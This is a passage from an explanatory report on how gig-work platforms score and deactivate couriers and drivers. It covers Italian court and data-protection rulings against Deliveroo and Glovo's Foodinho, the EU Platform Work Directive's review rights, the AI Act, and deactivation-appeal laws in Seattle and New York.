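Italian law, following an EU directive of 2000, prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as a disability, a religion or a personal belief, at a particular disadvantage. Italy's highest court had already held that personal beliefs include union allegiance. A company can defend such a rule by proving that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

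Riders who went on strike instead of working a session they had booked saw their reliability score fall. Deliveroo replied that strikers could protect their scores by cancelling beforehand, or by logging in and refusing every order. Judge Chiara Zompì rejected both suggestions. Cancelling early would let Deliveroo find replacements, which would defeat the strike. Logging in required riders to travel to the delivery zone, which amounted to turning up for work and was also impossible for riders who were ill or looking after a sick child.

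Deliveroo acknowledged that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions, and presented this as neutrality. The judge considered it the source of the discrimination, because the system penalized a rider who was sick or on strike the same way as one who stayed home for no good reason.

Testimony from Deliveroo's witness further weakened the defence. He said that staff corrected scores in two situations, when an accident had stopped a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. The company could therefore excuse absences but had decided not to do so for illness or strikes.

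Deliveroo's main justification was that its riders were self-employed. It also said that the system helped other riders, who could take the cancelled sessions. The judge answered that Deliveroo could encourage early cancellation but had to let riders justify an absence on legally protected grounds. Her order therefore does not rule out a ranking with proper exceptions.

### A claim without a named victim

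The unions could sue in their own right because the law allows this when discrimination affects a group whose members can't be directly identified. The Bologna judge held that they did not have to show that any rider was a union member or present a specific case of lost work. They had to supply facts that made discrimination plausible, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. The judge held Deliveroo's silence about its formula against the company. In Amsterdam in 2021, by contrast, the drivers lost because they did not contest Uber's account of a review they had never seen.

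Deliveroo said publicly that the trial had not revealed one actual instance of discrimination, according to All Global News' *Italian court rules against discriminatory Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm*. The order does not give the number of riders who lost shifts after striking, but a union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared for their future hours. Riders who give up a strike for that reason don't miss a session, so their scores would not drop and there would be no loss to prove.

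Deliveroo stopped using the scores for booking on 2 November 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, and asked the judge to close the case. She refused because the company still denied having discriminated. Because there was no longer a system to change, she ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000. The law journal article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes the order as probably Europe's first on algorithmic discrimination. An appeal court in Bologna also ruled on discrimination by Deliveroo's algorithm in December 2023. *Controvento* (2026), the NIdiL CGIL union handbook for such disputes, still presents the 2020 order as a victory.

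### The data protection authority's 2021 decisions

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Deliveroo and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in the summer of 2019. Its inspectors questioned staff and looked directly at the companies' systems.

Foodinho gave riders an "excellence score" and showed the shift calendar earlier to riders with higher scores. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) lists the weights: 35% for working at busy times, 35% for what the company called platform productivity, 15% for customers' feedback, 10% for orders delivered and 5% for feedback from restaurants and shops. Foodinho said that it kept some sessions open to everyone, that riders could see how their score was made up, and that staff could correct the score by hand after a complaint.

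That did not satisfy the Garante. According to its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, it accepted that Foodinho could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, but found no suitable measures to secure riders' rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The violation covered both the excellence score and Jarvis, the software that allocated orders. Foodinho's privacy notice had not mentioned automated scoring. Riders are unlikely to ask for a correction when the company has not properly explained the system, and staff are allowed, but not required, to correct a score.

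The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. It ordered the company to give riders a way to contest automated results, to check regularly that those results were accurate and fair, and to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. Euronews (2021) reported that Foodinho had 150 days to change the system.

In July 2021, the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. JD Supra reports that the Garante found the company insufficiently transparent about its software for both orders and shifts, and GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists the same failure to secure the right to contest. Deliveroo argued that its British parent company controlled all profiling of riders, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). If so, the people at the Italian company who received a rider's complaint could not change the rule.

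### How the unions got information about Glovo's score

A 2022 decree required Italian employers to inform both workers and unions about automated management systems, including their purposes, logic and parameters. Unions soon used the decree in court. In spring 2023 a court in Palermo held that Uber Eats had acted unlawfully against the unions by refusing them this information. Peluso (2023) notes in *Obbligo informativo e sistemi integralmente automatizzati* that Uber Eats had already informed the riders, but this made no difference. The court ruled the same way against Foodinho in June. Foodinho told the Tribunale di Torino (2023) that it had by then sent the unions the information, but NIdiL CGIL lists that case as another ruling against the company.

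NIdiL CGIL says judges have made clear that companies can't use trade secrecy to withhold such information when workers' fundamental rights are at stake. But the Palermo court took until December 2025 to confirm its June 2023 ruling against Foodinho.

The information cases also helped make a second discrimination claim possible. In November 2023 the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled on Foodinho's excellence score, in a case that again had no named victim. By then one part of the score, "contribution", depended on the number of deliveries over 28 days, and another on work at dinner time on weekends and holidays. Judge Fabio Montalto held that both discriminated indirectly against riders whose age, disability or family responsibilities limited how much they could work. The weekend criterion also disadvantaged observant Jewish riders, who do not work on the Sabbath.

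Foodinho argued that the score affected only how riders booked sessions, which were seldom full, and not how many orders they received. The judge replied that choosing hours before other riders is itself an advantage, and that a disadvantage exists even if it seldom occurs. However, the court rejected the unions' claim that Foodinho's use of facial recognition to log riders in was discriminatory (De Petris, 2024).

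This ruling goes further than the one in Bologna, which concerned Deliveroo's failure to allow any excuse for missing work. Illness and family care reduce output in most jobs, so the Palermo reasoning could apply to almost any reward for productivity. But Foodinho had not tried to show a business need for its criteria. It said the score existed to protect the riders. A company that could prove such a need might be able to keep a similar score.

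### Foodinho's second fine

In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo, and his account then received a deactivation message. Foodinho said an employee had disabled the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had sent the message in error. The Garante opened another investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861, often temporarily, for reasons such as an expired document. About 36,500 riders were active that year, so the number of blocks probably includes inactive accounts or counts some accounts more than once.

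Before deactivating an account, Foodinho emailed the rider, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply. Staff then considered the reply, but the procedure the company described set no deadline for them to do so. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the standard deactivation message did not tell riders that they could contest the decision.

The revised excellence score penalized absences less. Riders could now cancel without penalty until a minute before a session, and in Florence missed sessions made up only 5% of the score. But Foodinho rescaled each component against the other riders in the city. If the lowest rating was 4 and the highest 5, it stretched that range to 0–5, so a rider with 4.8 received a 4 and a rider with 4.6 received a 3. This magnified small differences, and a rider's score could fall just because others had improved.

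Customer feedback now counted for 33% of the score in Florence, up from 15% in the 2019 formula. The Garante had ordered safeguards against discriminatory use of this feedback in 2021, and Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) shows that it had to order them again. The Garante also required a right to human intervention and banned the use of riders' biometric data. Foodinho did not contest these orders, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. It paid the €5 million fine at a reduced rate and obtained 90 more days to comply.

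### Criminal investigations in Milan

In February 2026 prosecutors in Milan placed both companies' Italian arms under judicial supervision on suspicion of exploiting workers. LaPresse's *Illegal hiring, Glovo under investigation* (2026) reports that the case against Foodinho, Glovo's Italian arm, covers 40,000 riders, some of whom allegedly earned up to 76.95% less than the poverty line. The Deliveroo case covers 20,000, and Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reports that a judge has confirmed the supervision order. A business under such an order continues to operate, but court-appointed administrators help run it and authorise management decisions (Monaci, *Glovo under investigation for forced labour*, 2026).

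These are allegations about pay and employment conditions, and neither order is a conviction. Even so, the orders quickly led to promises of higher pay. Reuters' *Glovo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more in deal with prosecutors* (2026) reports that Foodinho agreed in May to raise pay by 40%. Euronext reported that Deliveroo said it would raise its minimum rate from €10 to €14 an hour and limit working hours. Riders can't start or direct a criminal investigation themselves, although 39 migrant workers gave evidence in the Foodinho case.

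### What a rider could do without a union

Every Sunday, Deliveroo told riders what time they could book shifts, but not which session had lowered their score. The company published the names of the two scores but not how it calculated them. Prisco spent months recording his orders, waiting times and penalties in a notebook, and he collected screenshots and messages from other riders. NIdiL CGIL credits this archive with helping to win the Bologna case, but few riders would do so much work to contest a lost shift.

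An internal appeal would have helped Marco little. Under Deliveroo's procedures, staff could restore scores only after an accident or a technical failure, so they could not have excused his flu. The court took a year to rule, and its order gave riders no back pay.

The lawsuit was a much better way to change the rule. Deliveroo abandoned the ranking throughout Italy, where it had about 8,000 riders in 2019, and this helped riders who had never complained or had not known why their hours were falling. The company did not attribute the change to the lawsuit, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit contributed. The change did not affect Frank, the software that assigned orders to riders once they had logged in. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) calls Frank the discriminatory algorithm, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank had nothing to do with the booking scores. Once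 the ranking was gone, riders may have had to compete for orders instead of hours.

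## The EU Platform Work Directive: explanation and human review as legal rights

Riders in Bologna and Palermo needed unions, lawyers and judges to find out how a score affected their hours. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) requires companies such as Deliveroo and Glovo to explain their scoring systems by a rider's first working day. If they suspend a rider, they must give written reasons and, on request, review the decision. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law, and most missed the deadline.

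### Who the rules cover

The directive's presumption of employment applies only where a platform directs and controls the work. Its chapter on algorithmic management covers everyone who works through a platform in the EU, including the self-employed, because legislators based it on data protection. The chapter also covers decisions that software supports but does not make, so having employees review each case would not exempt Uber.

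The chapter and the enforcement rules after it contain something on each of the seven elements of recourse:

| Element | Articles | What the platform owes, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 9 | Information about its automated systems by the first working day, before changes and on request |
| Reasons | 11 | An explanation without undue delay; written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect |
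| Access to evidence | 9, 21 | Portable personal data; any relevant evidence that a court or authority orders it to disclose |
| A reviewer with power | 10, 11 | A human decision before any suspension; a review on request |
| A deadline | 11 | A written reply within two weeks of the request |
| A remedy | 11, 18 | Correction within two weeks, or compensation |
| A way to change the rule | 10, 11, 13 | An evaluation at least every two years; consultation before substantial changes |

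### Banned data and compulsory disclosure

Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process certain data, including data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, private conversations, and anything collected while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms may not use data to predict whether someone will strike or join a union, or to infer characteristics such as ethnicity, health, disability or religion. They also may not identify a worker by searching a database of people's biometric data. That wording seems to allow an app to compare a rider's selfie with the same rider's stored photograph.

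These bans would not have helped the riders in Bologna, because Deliveroo's score used no data on illness or strikes.

Article 9 would have helped them more. It requires a platform to disclose the main parameters of its decision-making software, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. The platform must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers get a short version of this information in plain language and can ask for the full one. Their representatives receive the full version before the platform starts using the system, and Article 8 also entitles them to the platform's assessment of data-protection risks.

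The directive requires platforms to disclose roughly what the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose. Like the court's order, it probably doesn't require exact thresholds, but drivers no longer have to sue for the information.

Workers also can't tell from general information when a system has started to disadvantage them. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay on the platform for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A lower search ranking could cause this, but so could weak demand. The right to an explanation is of little use to a freelancer who doesn't know there was a decision to ask about.

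### Who decides, and who reviews

Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions, this rule has no exceptions. It covers a suspension of one evening as well as a permanent one, so Uber's defence that its fraud suspensions were usually brief would not matter.

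The directive does not define how much thought a person has to give a decision. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override it. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these employees for doing that job, even if they clear more riders than a manager would like. But the directive attaches these conditions to oversight and evaluation, and doesn't expressly extend them to the employee who signs off a suspension. Courts will probably have to settle whether approving a suspension with a quick click is enough, as the Amsterdam judges did for Uber.

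Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that the software took or supported, which could include a low place in the queue for shifts. The platform must name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. It must also give written reasons for suspensions, refused payments and other serious decisions, without waiting for a request. The worker, or a representative, can then ask for a review.

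Article 11, headed "Human review", does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who took the decision, or to come from outside the company. The review is still an internal appeal, though it is better documented.

Article 11 does not apply to "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for people and firms that sell to consumers through an online intermediary. The typical case is probably a self-employed handyman who finds household customers through a marketplace app.

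### A suspension with dates

Suppose that Dana, the invented courier whose phone signal drifts beside a tower block, works in a country that has copied the directive word for word into its law. On Friday 5 March 2027, the software records a third delivery more than 150 metres from the customer's address. An employee, rather than the software alone, now has to decide whether to lock the account, and Dana must have written reasons by the time any suspension takes effect. "Violating platform rules" would hardly count as a reason, so if the account is locked that evening, Dana should learn then which three deliveries are in dispute.

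Dana speaks to the contact person on Monday and asks for a review on Wednesday 10 March. The platform has until Wednesday 24 March to send a precise, substantiated reply. If the suspension infringed Dana's rights, the platform must also correct it "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". This deadline is poorly drafted. Read literally, the two weeks start with the suspension and end on Friday 19 March, five days before the platform has to answer. If "the decision" means the outcome of the review, Dana may have to wait until 7 April. At €450 a week, Dana loses about €900 on the first reading and €2,100 on the second. The first reading makes sense only if the courier asks for a review on the day of the suspension, so that both periods end together. National laws could remove the ambiguity by stating when the two weeks begin.

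The evidence may come too late. Dana can request the location trace under the GDPR, but the platform normally has a month to answer, so a request made on 5 March might not be answered until 5 April. The directive's right to portable data, which includes ratings and reviews, has no shorter deadline. Article 21 allows a court or authority to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, and a court can order disclosure even if the evidence is confidential. But Dana or a union would first have to start proceedings.

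Dana also stays suspended during the review. If the platform unlocks the account on 24 March, it may argue that it has corrected the decision and owes nothing more, because Article 11 requires compensation only where correction is impossible. Dana could reply that no one can restore nearly three weeks of missed shifts. Article 18 offers a better basis for claiming compensation. It provides a general right to redress, including "adequate compensation for the damage sustained", and access to timely, impartial dispute resolution. The European Union left national governments to define "timely".

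A union can bring the case on Dana's behalf. The platform must not punish Dana for complaining, and if it ends Dana's contract in circumstances that suggest retaliation, it generally has to prove it had another reason. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's limits for breaches of the chapter.

A more basic difficulty is that the platform has to correct a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights. If the location record was wrong, Dana has a good argument, since data protection law requires accurate data. If the record was accurate but the 150-metre rule is unreasonable, the directive offers less help, because it doesn't generally require suspensions to be fair or proportionate. Dana would need to find such a requirement in national employment or contract law. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the directive provides extensive procedure but few substantive rights.

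### Changing the rule behind the decision

If the platform finds that it infringed Dana's rights, Article 11 requires it to take steps to avoid similar decisions, if appropriate by modifying the software or no longer using it. One successful complaint about the tower block should then protect the next courier. This improves on an ordinary appeal, although the platform chooses the steps and there may be no outside check on them.

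Platforms also have to evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. In that time, a platform could suspend many couriers under a bad rule. Article 13 also requires platforms to consult representatives before introducing an automated system or changing one substantially. Representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. An OECD experiment in three German firms, which Aloisi and De Stefano cite, suggests that consultation can improve jobs without reducing productivity. But after consulting, a platform may still go ahead over the representatives' objections.

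Self-employed workers have weaker rights than employees. Under Article 15, their representatives can obtain information about the systems and request reviews, but have no right to be consulted under Article 13. A rider who remains self-employed can therefore contest a suspension but has no say in the rule that caused it.

Even employees may have no representatives for a platform to consult. Parekh and Bell report in *EU Platform Work Directive* that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on 28 January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council, the elected body that represents staff in a workplace. They also quote an Irish lawyer who expects many platforms in Ireland to inform workers directly, which the directive permits where there are no representatives. Those workers would be told about a change but have no influence over it.

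Article 20 may help such workers more than its wording suggests. Platforms must let workers contact each other and their representatives privately, and may not monitor what they write. Couriers who never meet could then discover that several of them had been suspended after deliveries to the same building, the sort of evidence Prisco had to collect by hand in Naples.

### The position after the deadline

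On 1 December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted four countries. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, identified the fourth as Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

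The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Until a country passes its own law, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Dana's timetable would therefore be a legal right in Tallinn, if Estonia's law follows the text, but not yet in Berlin, because Germany hasn't drafted its law.

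On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to open infringement proceedings promptly. These can end in fines. In 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers that was due in 2021. Because fines can come years after a deadline, the threat of one is unlikely to make governments act faster this winter.

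Some of the delay stems from how governments reached agreement. ETF's *800 days later, Member States Slam Door Shut on Platform Work Directive*, a statement by European transport unions, condemned governments for rejecting an earlier deal after more than two years of negotiations. Parekh and Bell trace the deadlock mainly to EU-wide criteria for presuming employment. Governments accepted the text in March 2024, at the third attempt, with the criteria left largely to each country. That October, no government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was divided, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog. The compromise made an EU agreement possible, but each country then had to debate the criteria again.

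Germany's debate over the directive now includes subcontracting. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government was considering whether to require platforms to employ their workers directly. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, called for this requirement in food and grocery delivery on 25 September. Bronowicka and Kocher also favour such a requirement in *Employees without Employers* (2026). Subcontracting makes appeals harder because a courier's formal employer may have no control over the app that made the decision. Article 3 requires equal protection for subcontracted workers but leaves governments to decide how to provide it.

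### What platforms and unions object to

Parekh and Bell, who write for Littler, a law firm that represents employers, call the consultation duties "onerous" and warn of "a slew of misclassification claims" once the presumption of employment takes effect. Their Irish colleague Barry Reynolds is less alarmed. He expects platforms to rebut the presumption in many cases, for example where people do not provide the service personally.

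Requiring a human decision also has drawbacks. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver is drunk, software could block the account within a second, but the platform now needs an employee on duty to make that decision. A small platform may struggle to pay for a night shift, although Uber can afford one. The directive makes no exception for emergencies. A narrow one, followed by human review within hours, might have been sensible.

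However, Simet and Bacciarelli write that nearly a third of the platform workers in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from one American state, but if the error rate is anywhere near that high, a check before suspension would save many people from losing income while they wait for a correction.

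Unions mostly support the directive but worry about how governments will implement it. A guide from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) urges members to defend the new rights against attempts to "hollow them out" as countries write the directive into national law. Stawiska reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. Article 26 bars governments from using the directive to justify lowering protection, but they can usually find other grounds. *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026) reports that 14 delivery workers' unions in Greece asked the labour ministry in October for stronger protections than the directive requires.

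### Employees outside platform work

A warehouse worker or shop assistant gets none of these rights from the directive. The nearest equivalent is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which treats many employment systems as high-risk, including those that recruit staff, monitor and evaluate performance, influence promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Most of the Act's duties fall on the company that supplies the system. EPRS (2026) notes that employers only have to inform workers before using it and ensure human oversight.

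Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms an employee, the employee can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article sets no deadline for the answer and gives no right to a review. Since the Act covers only AI, a simple program that issues a warning after three late arrivals may fall outside it.

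The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) gives December 2027 as the start of the requirement for human oversight of algorithmic management. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little practical use before then. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, except for medical and safety purposes.

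Pannini and Benassi's research on British call centres, which are outside EU law, suggests that review matters to people who still have their jobs as well as to those who have lost them. Of the telecoms and finance workers they surveyed, 81.3% faced constant voice recording, typically with software that analyses sentiment. Union representatives said that the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This finding is about attitudes and doesn't show how many wrong scores managers corrected.

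Some countries already go further than the EU. Spain requires any employer that uses algorithms in employment decisions to disclose how they work, according to a Spanish lawyer quoted by Parekh and Bell. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act for the whole EU. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for action. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* adds that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several.

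The Commission had not published the proposal by 1 December. That day, according to EFBWW, the European building workers' federation, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand a strong one. Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it early that month. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review, oblige employers to suspend harmful systems, and keep them responsible for software they buy from vendors. industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, has published a demand for rules based on keeping a "human in control", together with ETUC's complaint that the Commission's consultation often "shies away from the clear and incisive solutions needed".

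A proposal would only start the process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in late 2021, and the deadline for member states to put it into national law came five years later. On the same timetable, a shop assistant would get comparable rights at the end of 2031.

### The ILO convention on platform work

In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026) describes how Human Rights Watch campaigned for binding standards before the June negotiations, using a report on workers in nine countries, including India, Kenya and Kuwait. Simet and Bacciarelli now want governments to ratify the convention as a minimum standard for gig workers worldwide.

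An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and workers there will still depend on national laws and on inspectors or courts to apply them. The United States has ratified only a small share of the ILO's conventions, so drivers there are more likely to get a right of appeal from a city or a state.

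## Appeals against deactivation in Seattle, New York and Australia

Seattle, New York City and Australia have passed laws that let gig workers appeal against deactivation, but the laws differ on who hears the appeal. In Seattle the company hears it first, and a worker who disagrees with its decision can sue. New York's law would let Uber and Lyft drivers appeal to a city agency or a court, but a federal judge blocked it a week before it was due to take effect. Australian platform workers can go to the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that also hears unfair dismissal claims.

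### Seattle's limits on deactivation

Seattle's ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers delivery couriers and some other app-based workers, but not ride-hail drivers. A federal appeals court reprinted the ordinance's main rules in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). A company must give workers a written deactivation policy specific enough that they know how to avoid breaking it. The policy must also be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations", and the ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test. For example, a company may not deactivate couriers for working too few hours, turning down offers or complaining to the media about their pay.

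A company also can't deactivate a courier solely because of a low average customer rating. The city thought ratings were "highly likely" to reflect bias against workers of certain races and ethnicities. The company can still use ratings if it also considers something else, such as the comments customers left with them.

Before most deactivations, the company has to investigate fairly and show that the worker more likely than not broke the rule. The penalty must be proportionate and take account of mitigating circumstances, such as a good work history.

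The EU's Platform Work Directive has no general requirement of this kind. Such a requirement would help Dana, the invented courier, if the location record was accurate but a locked gate had kept Dana away from the building. Dana could accept the record and still argue that losing the account is a disproportionate penalty.

### How a Seattle courier appeals

The company normally has to give a courier 14 days' notice of deactivation and provide the records behind its decision. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the courier then has 90 days to challenge the decision through the company's own procedure. The courier can sue once the company has replied, or 14 days after submitting the challenge if the company hasn't replied.

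In its *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy* (2025), Uber promises that a member of its team will review the account and any photos, videos or documents the courier submits. Unless extraordinary circumstances cause a delay, Uber will email a statement within 14 days that gives evidence for the deactivation and answers the courier's claims.

The notice period and the time limit for a reply are both 14 days, so a courier who objects immediately could have an answer before the account closes. If Dana gets notice on 1 March and files a challenge that day, the reply is due on 15 March, the day the deactivation would take effect. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a platform can give its reasons on the day it suspends the account, so Dana would lose income throughout the review.

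The main weakness is that the city can enforce only part of the ordinance for now. According to the office's *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, the city can already act if a company fails to give notice, withholds records, ignores a challenge or retaliates against a worker. It can't investigate whether the company had a permissible reason for the deactivation until 1 June 2027. Until then, if a company sends the required documents on time but relies on a false complaint, the courier has to sue without the city's help. Few couriers can afford a lawyer to recover several weeks of delivery earnings.

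In March 2026, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reported that 249 workers had asked for information about the law since January 2025. Staff had helped more than 30 of them get their accounts back and had made companies redo the deactivation process correctly in more than 20 cases.

The 249 includes people who only had a question and leaves out couriers who appealed to the company without contacting the city, so the 30 reactivations don't give a success rate of one in eight for appeals. They are still encouraging, since the office obtained them without any power to judge the companies' reasons. Some companies presumably found it easier to restore an account than to defend a decision they had not documented. Since July 2025, companies have also had to send the city aggregated data every quarter, which could help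 show how common deactivation is.

### The free-speech challenge to Seattle's ordinance

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart argued that Seattle was violating their right to free speech by making them write a deactivation policy and dictating what it could contain. They wanted a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the city from enforcing the disputed rules against them while the case continued. Their appeal did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations.

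The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their request two to one on 4 March 2026. Judge Richard Clifton wrote for the majority that the ordinance regulates conduct, namely deactivating workers, and that any effect on speech is incidental. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring likewise forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech.

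The majority added that the ordinance would survive even if it did regulate speech. Governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, and can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. A single web page would be enough to inform workers of the policy, and the company could add that it disagreed with the city's rules.

In a partial dissent, Judge Mark Bennett argued that a deactivation policy expresses opinions as well as facts. Safety and efficiency often conflict, so a company that decides which behaviour to punish has to take a position on how to balance them. Bennett added that the effect on speech is harder to call incidental because the city can already fine companies over their written policies but can't punish unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. The majority replied that workers can already sue over any violation.

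Bennett makes a good point about timing, but the majority is more persuasive on what the ordinance requires companies to disclose. A courier who reads that three flags in thirty days will lock an account learns a fact about the company's rules. The company must have a policy that is reasonably related to safety and efficiency, but it doesn't have to explain publicly why the policy strikes the right balance.

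All three judges agreed that the ordinance was clear enough to follow. Bennett would have sent the speech question back to the lower court rather than strike the ordinance down. The companies asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and Morse (2026) reports in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* that the city opposed this request in June. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it doesn't finally decide whether the ordinance is constitutional.

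The case matters beyond Seattle because any law that requires notice and reasons forces a company to communicate something. If American courts treated that as a serious restriction on free speech, any law giving workers a right to an explanation would be vulnerable.

### New York's just-cause law

New York City's Local Law 52 would go further than Seattle's ordinance by letting drivers appeal directly to the city. According to Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion piece against the law, a deactivated driver could appeal to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection or go to court. The department planned to spend $73.4 million on a compliance office with hundreds of staff and lawyers.

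Under New York City's driver protection law, Uber and Lyft would need "just cause" or a "bona fide economic reason" to deactivate a driver, and would normally have to give 14 days' notice. Just cause includes fraud, account sharing and "egregious misconduct", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over 'Reckless' Driver Protection Law* (2026). An article in *Reason* criticizes the economic ground as unclear, because the law defines it only as a "proportionate reduction" in sales or profit from the previous quarter.

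The law also applies to deactivations since 2019. Quartz (2026) reports that thousands of drivers could seek reinstatement. Some might get their accounts back solely because they had not received the required notice (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*). This is one of the harder parts of the law to defend, because Uber and Lyft could not have complied with a notice rule that didn't exist yet.

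The City Council passed the law in January 2026 by 46 votes to 5, overriding a veto by the former mayor, Eric Adams. Adams had warned of an expensive new bureaucracy. Uber and Lyft sued in June. On 21 July, Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction that stops the city from enforcing the law while the lawsuits continue.

Woods relied on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which restricts laws that interfere with existing contracts. Such a law can still be valid if it serves a broad public purpose. *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Woods thought the companies would probably show that the law "substantially impairs" their contracts with drivers. The judge also found that the law would probably fail the public-purpose test because it protected "a narrow class of drivers".

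The argument about a narrow class rests partly on how rarely drivers are deactivated. Woods noted that Uber deactivates about 1% of its drivers. Reason calculates that, if Lyft's rate is similar, the total is just under 900 people, or about 0.01% of New York's population.

But the city's population is a strange comparison, since most New Yorkers don't drive for Uber or Lyft. A law against unfair dismissal gives a remedy to few workers in any given year, because most aren't dismissed. It also protects the rest, who can refuse an unsafe trip or complain about their pay with less fear of losing their accounts.

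The low number of deactivations is a better argument against the cost of the compliance office. Divided among 900 cases, $73.4 million comes to more than $81,000 each. The cost per case would be lower if the budget covered several years, or if the office also received thousands of older cases. Even so, the city would need to explain why it couldn't use a smaller tribunal or start with new cases only.

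The New York ruling doesn't contradict the Seattle ruling, because the courts considered different parts of the Constitution. Uber and Lyft also made free-speech arguments in New York, but Woods based the injunction on their contracts. Unions and workers' rights groups have asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, to lift the injunction, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

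### The lawsuit over New York's delivery workers

A separate New York measure, Local Law 34, covers delivery workers and is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires companies to give reasons, use milder penalties before deactivation and provide an independent appeal. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to block it. Lebowitz gives the notice period as 120 days, which is surprising because Amazon calls the drivers' law, which requires 14 days' notice, "nearly identical".

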